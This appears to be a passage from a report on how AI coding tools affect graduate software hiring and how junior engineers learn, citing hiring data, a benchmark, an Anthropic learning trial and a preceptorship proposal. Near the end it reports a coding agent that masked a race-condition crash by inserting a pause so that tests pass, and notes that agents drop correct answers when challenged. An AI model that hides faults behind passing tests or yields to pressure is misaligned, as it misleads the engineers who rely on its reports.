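That is good evidence against a general collapse in graduate employment, and it agrees with the Stanford finding that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. It is less informative about programmers, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and the other graduates in the survey can mask problems in one field. *Graduating into Disruption*, a September 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, separates graduates by field of study. Among those whose subjects were most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings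 by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

The two results can both be true. Suppose one graduate in five studied a highly exposed subject. Even if all of the 5-point fall in that group's employment showed up as unemployment, the unemployment rate for all graduates would rise by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss over three months.

### How much of this is AI?

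By the summer of 2026, Orosz's original explanation was somewhat less convincing. Most companies had moved to hybrid work by 2023 or 2024, so the difficulty of training people remotely should have been easing when the graduate share fell. The evidence for a surplus of senior engineers was mixed. In July 2026, US hiring managers complained to Orosz that they could hardly find engineering managers or engineers above senior level, and an executive in New York found people with less than ten years' experience much easier to hire. But in June, SignalFire had calculated that there were more experienced candidates per opening than at any time in the past decade. If SignalFire is right, a manager with one vacancy still has little reason to risk hiring a beginner.

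Much of the fall in hiring came before AI tools were any good, so AI didn't start the slump. But the gap kept widening through the first half of 2026, while engineering openings grew and the older causes should have been fading. AI has most likely added to the shortage of first jobs since about 2025. The size of its effect is still unclear, and it may well be smaller than the drop from three in ten to one in ten implies.

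AI may also make it harder for beginners to get hired, even if it does none of their work. Orosz's July article describes many managers who have stopped reading applications sent in response to job adverts, because AI tools let candidates produce polished CVs and submit them by the hundred. Mike Julian said that when his company, DuckBill Group, was hiring engineers, it received about 1,000 applications a day, of which maybe two were relevant. He had mostly given up on such applications, and all of his recent hires had come through personal contacts or his own LinkedIn searches.

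Engineers with ten years of experience have former colleagues who can recommend them. Most new graduates don't, and recruiters find little on their profiles. A manager who can't read 1,000 applications may well judge applicants by their university, which would help explain why elite graduates' share has grown. Economists who measure how much of a programmer's work AI can do would miss this effect, because it would hold back beginners even if AI tools couldn't write code.

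## What should new engineers learn when AI writes the code?

By January 2026 Orosz had stopped typing most of his own code. Over the winter break he had AI coding agents build some features he had been putting off for months, then released a few hundred lines that he had prompted for, read and tested but not written. He merged some of them from his phone while travelling. The work was low-risk, and automated tests covered all the business logic. Even so, the experience helped persuade him that AI would write 90% or more of the code for many developers that year. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026) considered which skills would then lose value and which would gain it.

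### Skills that lose value

Product managers and designers can now build prototypes without a developer. Orosz expects companies to assume that every developer can build them quickly too.

Knowing many programming languages should also count for less. Teams that use Go have often preferred to hire people who already know it, but an engineer can now ask AI to explain an unfamiliar codebase and make a decent first attempt at a change. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, an extract from the essay, Orosz admits that AI does better than he does in languages he knows less well.

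He makes a similar argument about frontend engineers, who build what users see, and backend engineers, who build the servers and data storage behind it. A backend engineer can prompt an agent for reasonable frontend code, so Orosz struggles to see why a startup would hire one of each. Six months later, some employers seemed to disagree. An engineer in London who had worked on frontend, backend and internal tools told Orosz in July 2026 that they couldn't even get a first interview without a speciality.

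His prediction about well-defined tickets matters most to beginners. A ticket is a written request for one piece of work, such as fixing a reported bug. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already gives all its tickets to its own agent, and a developer decides whether to merge the result or improve it. Orosz was thinking mainly of workplaces where managers write detailed instructions for developers to follow without question. But well-defined tickets were also typical junior work, so juniors lose practice when agents do them.

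Orosz also expects developers to hand most refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) to AI, because describing the new structure is much faster than typing it. A large refactor can still break something nobody thought to check, so he expects ways of validating code to become more important.

### Skills that gain value

Orosz expects more demand for the habits of a technical lead, the engineer who plans a team's work, assigns it and answers for the result. In *Where is AI taking us?*, a January 2026 podcast episode hosted by Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, he gave the example of Peter Steinberger, who built a popular personal AI assistant. Steinberger runs five or more AI agents at once. He questions each one about its plan, lets it start only when he is satisfied, and controls which changes go into the product.

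Steinberger also told Orosz's readers that he had stopped reading the code his agents generate. This probably works for him because he has about 20 years' experience and keeps the design of the whole system in his head, but a new graduate who copied the habit would have neither advantage.

Orosz expects product sense, a feel for what customers need and what is worth building, to become a basic requirement at startups. He told Hanselman that some recent job adverts listed empathy for customers but no technologies, and that engineers at these companies were setting up their own meetings with customers. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, likewise thinks juniors will have to deal with product, economics and people much earlier. He also recommends learning the theory of computing, because its core principles hardly change when the tools do.

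The remaining skills are sound engineering practices, such as testing and review. AI can produce long-winded code or duplicate what's already in the codebase. That's acceptable in a throwaway prototype, but Orosz thinks people still need to read code when they extend mature software or when security matters. He also expects poor engineering practices to hurt companies sooner. If one change in 50 breaks something, a team that goes from 50 changes a week to 150 will have three breakages a week instead of one.

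Some companies seem to have experienced this already. *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) reports figures that the productivity specialist Laura Tacho presented at Orosz's conference in February. Some organisations using AI had twice as many incidents affecting customers, while others had half as many. Tacho attributed the difference to AI amplifying whatever habits a company already has.

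### The evidence by late 2026

The prediction about who types the code looked right almost immediately. At an AI-heavy conference in San Francisco that February, Orosz spoke with only one engineer who still wrote more code by hand than with agents, and even that engineer, who worked in C and assembly, generated between a third and a half of it. People at such a conference are hardly typical, but LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026) reports that Spotify's co-chief executive also told investors its best developers hadn't written a line of code since December.

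It is harder to tell whether the code is good enough to keep. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test this. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) announced the first version in June in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers of open-source projects helped define what they would accept. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent receives a project's code and one reported issue, works alone, and is then scored using hidden tests and a checklist written by maintainers. The score depends on whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

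The October version is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November.

The model's 49% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. Each solution earns a weighted score across the checklist, or zero if it fails an essential item. If 60 of 100 solutions passed the essential items and those 60 averaged 82% on the checklist, the model would score about 49%.

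These results fit Orosz's forecast fairly well. Cognition finds that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. A well-defined ticket removes much of the first two problems because someone has already worked out the request and written down the constraints. So an agent may do far better on the tickets juniors used to get than on FrontierCode. An engineer who can work out what belongs in a ticket is harder to replace, but scores are rising so quickly that a student choosing a degree now can't count on that lasting.

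### Orosz's advice to graduates

Orosz wrote the January essay mainly for people who already had jobs. Most of his direct advice to beginners is older, and some of it predates ChatGPT. In *Advice for Less Experienced Software Engineers in the Current Tech Market*, Orosz (2022) recommended applying where fewer people apply, such as local companies outside the tech industry, agencies, and in-office jobs. When his team at Uber advertised four internships in Amsterdam in 2018, it received 500 qualified applications within three days. His own first full-time job was at a little-known Hungarian consultancy, and he took about eight years to work his way up to Uber. He told graduates with only one offer to take it.

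He repeated much of this in 2024, when Bilic Arar asked him in *The Pragmatic Engineer's Career Advice for Tough Times* how juniors could stand out. He also advised them to have some code of their own in production, where real people can use it. On the podcast A Life Engineered, he suggested building apps that earn $1 from strangers. To earn even that much, an app has to solve a problem somebody else has, run reliably on their device and take a payment. AI can write most of that app, but somebody still has to find out what a stranger would pay for.

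Orosz's view of open-source work has shifted. In 2022 he recommended it as a hard but effective way to stand out. In 2024 he thought it unrealistic for very junior engineers to contribute anything significant. By July 2026 he was again saying that it helps juniors get noticed, as do side projects, according to YouTube Summaries' *Career, Hiring, and AI Advice* (2026).

Orosz told Hanselman that the most successful people will do a task by hand first and automate it once they are sick of it. His example was Chip Huyen, who sorted about 900 code repositories largely by hand for her book on building AI products. He also advises engineers to try every new tool themselves before believing what people write about it online.

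This advice is slightly at odds with his own decision to let AI write his code. But he made that decision after many years of writing code himself, and in the extract about grief he recalls how lost he felt in the codebase at his first job. Graduates who follow his advice will have to write some code by hand even when an employer would happily let them generate it.

### Learning from a bug fix

The best-known argument for this in Orosz's newsletter came from a guest, Addy Osmani, an engineering leader at Google. *How AI-assisted coding will change software engineering* (Osmani, 2025) argued that AI tools help experienced engineers more than beginners. Osmani had watched senior engineers split generated code into smaller parts, add cases the AI had missed and question its design, while juniors more often accepted the AI's answer. The original version, *The 70% problem*, describes where this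 can lead. Someone who doesn't understand the code asks AI to fix a bug, the fix breaks something else, and the next fix creates two more problems.

Osmani tells people new to these tools to start with small, isolated tasks and review every generated line. Orosz added comments to the article, agreeing that senior engineers can "aim" the tools better because they know what good output looks like. Osmani was relying on his own observations, and the tools have improved a lot since. His worry about learning still applies, because beginners have even less reason to look at the code when the tools are better.

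Suppose a shop's monthly sales report leaves out most orders from the last day of the month, and a junior engineer has to fix it. The October report counts orders from 1 October through 31 October, but the database treats "31 October" as midnight at the start of that day, so the report leaves out orders placed after that.

One junior pastes the complaint into an AI tool, which moves the upper limit to 1 November. The missing orders appear, the existing tests pass, and the junior submits the change. But the report now also includes anything sold at exactly midnight on 1 November. The company charges its subscribers at that moment, so their renewals count towards both October and November.

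Another junior makes a prediction before asking for any code. If the limit means midnight at the start of 31 October, the report should include an order placed at that moment and miss one placed at nine that morning. The junior creates both orders, plus a third at midnight on 1 November, and the old code behaves as predicted. The AI's change adds the nine o'clock order to the report, but it also adds the third, so the limit should be "before 1 November". When a colleague reviews the change, the junior can explain that every order must belong to exactly one month, and might ask which time zone the company uses.

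The best models of late 2026 would probably get this right on the first try. The first junior would then also submit correct code, but still wouldn't know why the report had been wrong.

Real cases can be harder to spot. Russinovich and Hanselman's *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* describes an agent that responded to a crash by inserting a short pause. The crash came from a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in the wrong order. A pause can keep the fault from appearing in tests without fixing it. When challenged, the agent said its fix was wrong, but agents also abandon correct answers when challenged, so asking "are you sure?" is a poor substitute for understanding the code.

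#### The Anthropic trial

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI assistance affects learning in a randomised trial for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, Trio, which runs several operations at once. Only half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just used.

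The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on debugging questions, and debugging is the skill an engineer most needs when checking an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who left the coding or debugging to it typically scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the stronger engineers may simply have asked better questions. The trial also covered only one session with a chat assistant, so it doesn't measure the effects of working with agents for a year. Still, Anthropic sells coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

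### Getting hired

Amit Matani of Wellfound told Orosz in 2025 that three things lead employers to approach juniors: a well-known university or employer, projects that show they can build production-ready software, and fluency with AI tools. Across all levels of experience, profiles with well-known names get up to 20 to 50 times as many approaches as similar profiles without them, which fits with the growing share of graduate jobs going to people from elite universities. Graduates can't do much about the names on their profiles, but they can still work on their projects and their skill with AI tools.

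The manager in Boston who was filling most roles with very junior people said he would never hire an engineer with "a whiff of anti-AI bias". For many of his openings, he valued practical skill with AI tools more than experience with very large systems. But he gave permanent jobs only to the best interns.

Other managers care less about AI fluency. A technical lead at a Los Angeles startup told Orosz in July 2026 that they would rather hire someone with good judgement who was behind on AI than someone with an elaborate collection of agents and prompts. Interviews may increasingly test both judgement and AI fluency. According to YouTube Summaries, Orosz expects companies to set exercises that allow AI, followed by in-person rounds without it. The startup Wordsmith AI is redesigning its interviews to test whether candidates can correct AI output.

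Getting the interview may be harder, because so many managers distrust applications sent in response to job adverts. A software architect at a mid-sized US company told Orosz that the company had interviewed only developers already in its network. Orosz doubts that most companies ignore such applications completely, but he sees a strong shift towards referrals.

A new graduate's network probably consists of classmates who found jobs a year earlier, colleagues from an internship and perhaps a few freelance clients. Orosz built references at university by taking freelance projects below the market rate. In 2022 he also suggested that applicants to a startup build something with its public API, because almost nobody did. An AI agent can now help build such a project in an afternoon, so these projects probably impress employers less than they did then.

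### Training by employers

This advice helps one graduate beat another to a job, but it doesn't create more jobs. A side project also can't teach someone what it's like to change a ten-year-old system that thousands of customers use. People mostly learn that at work, from colleagues who know the system.

Hanselman and Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, argue that agents multiply a senior engineer's output but slow down juniors, who can't yet direct the agents or check their work. This gives companies a reason to hire only seniors, which would eventually leave no new seniors to hire. Russinovich and Hanselman therefore want employers to keep hiring juniors and accept that they will initially reduce a team's capacity.

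They propose borrowing the role of preceptor from nursing, where an experienced practitioner is formally responsible for training newcomers on the job. Each software preceptor would take three to five juniors for at least a year on real product teams, compared with the ten or so juniors per lead that are common on traditional teams. Preceptors would explain their reasoning aloud as they prompt, debug and review, and would read the juniors' chats with AI to find gaps in their knowledge. Coding assistants would have a mode for juniors that asks questions before it offers code. Orosz had tried something like this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told Hanselman that it looked like a good idea but "didn't really work".

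Cost is an obvious difficulty. If a preceptor with four juniors spends half the week on them, each junior takes up an eighth of a senior engineer's time, on top of the junior's own salary. LeadDev notes that investors may not like the slower development. Companies also fear that a competitor will hire their juniors once they are trained. Hanselman and Russinovich discuss this problem, and ways universities could help, in *A Public 1-1 for Software Engineering Preceptorship*. Hospitals pay for preceptors partly because replacing nurses is expensive. In Heavybit's *The AI Preceptorship Model with Scott Hanselman*, Hanselman explains that hospitals also judge preceptors by whether they turn new nurses into experienced ones. Few software companies judge their senior engineers that way.

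One reply is that juniors with AI now contribute much sooner, so they need less of this investment. In February 2026, engineering leaders told Orosz that new graduates were more productive with AI tools than mid-career engineers. Data from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, showed that AI had greatly shortened onboarding for new hires. If a junior's work is worth their salary after three months instead of a year, the company loses less when they leave.

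But engineers can contribute sooner without learning sooner. In Anthropic's trial, the engineers with AI finished their tasks about as fast as those without it, but understood less of what they had built. A manager who counted only finished tasks would have seen no difference between the groups and might have decided that neither needed a preceptor.
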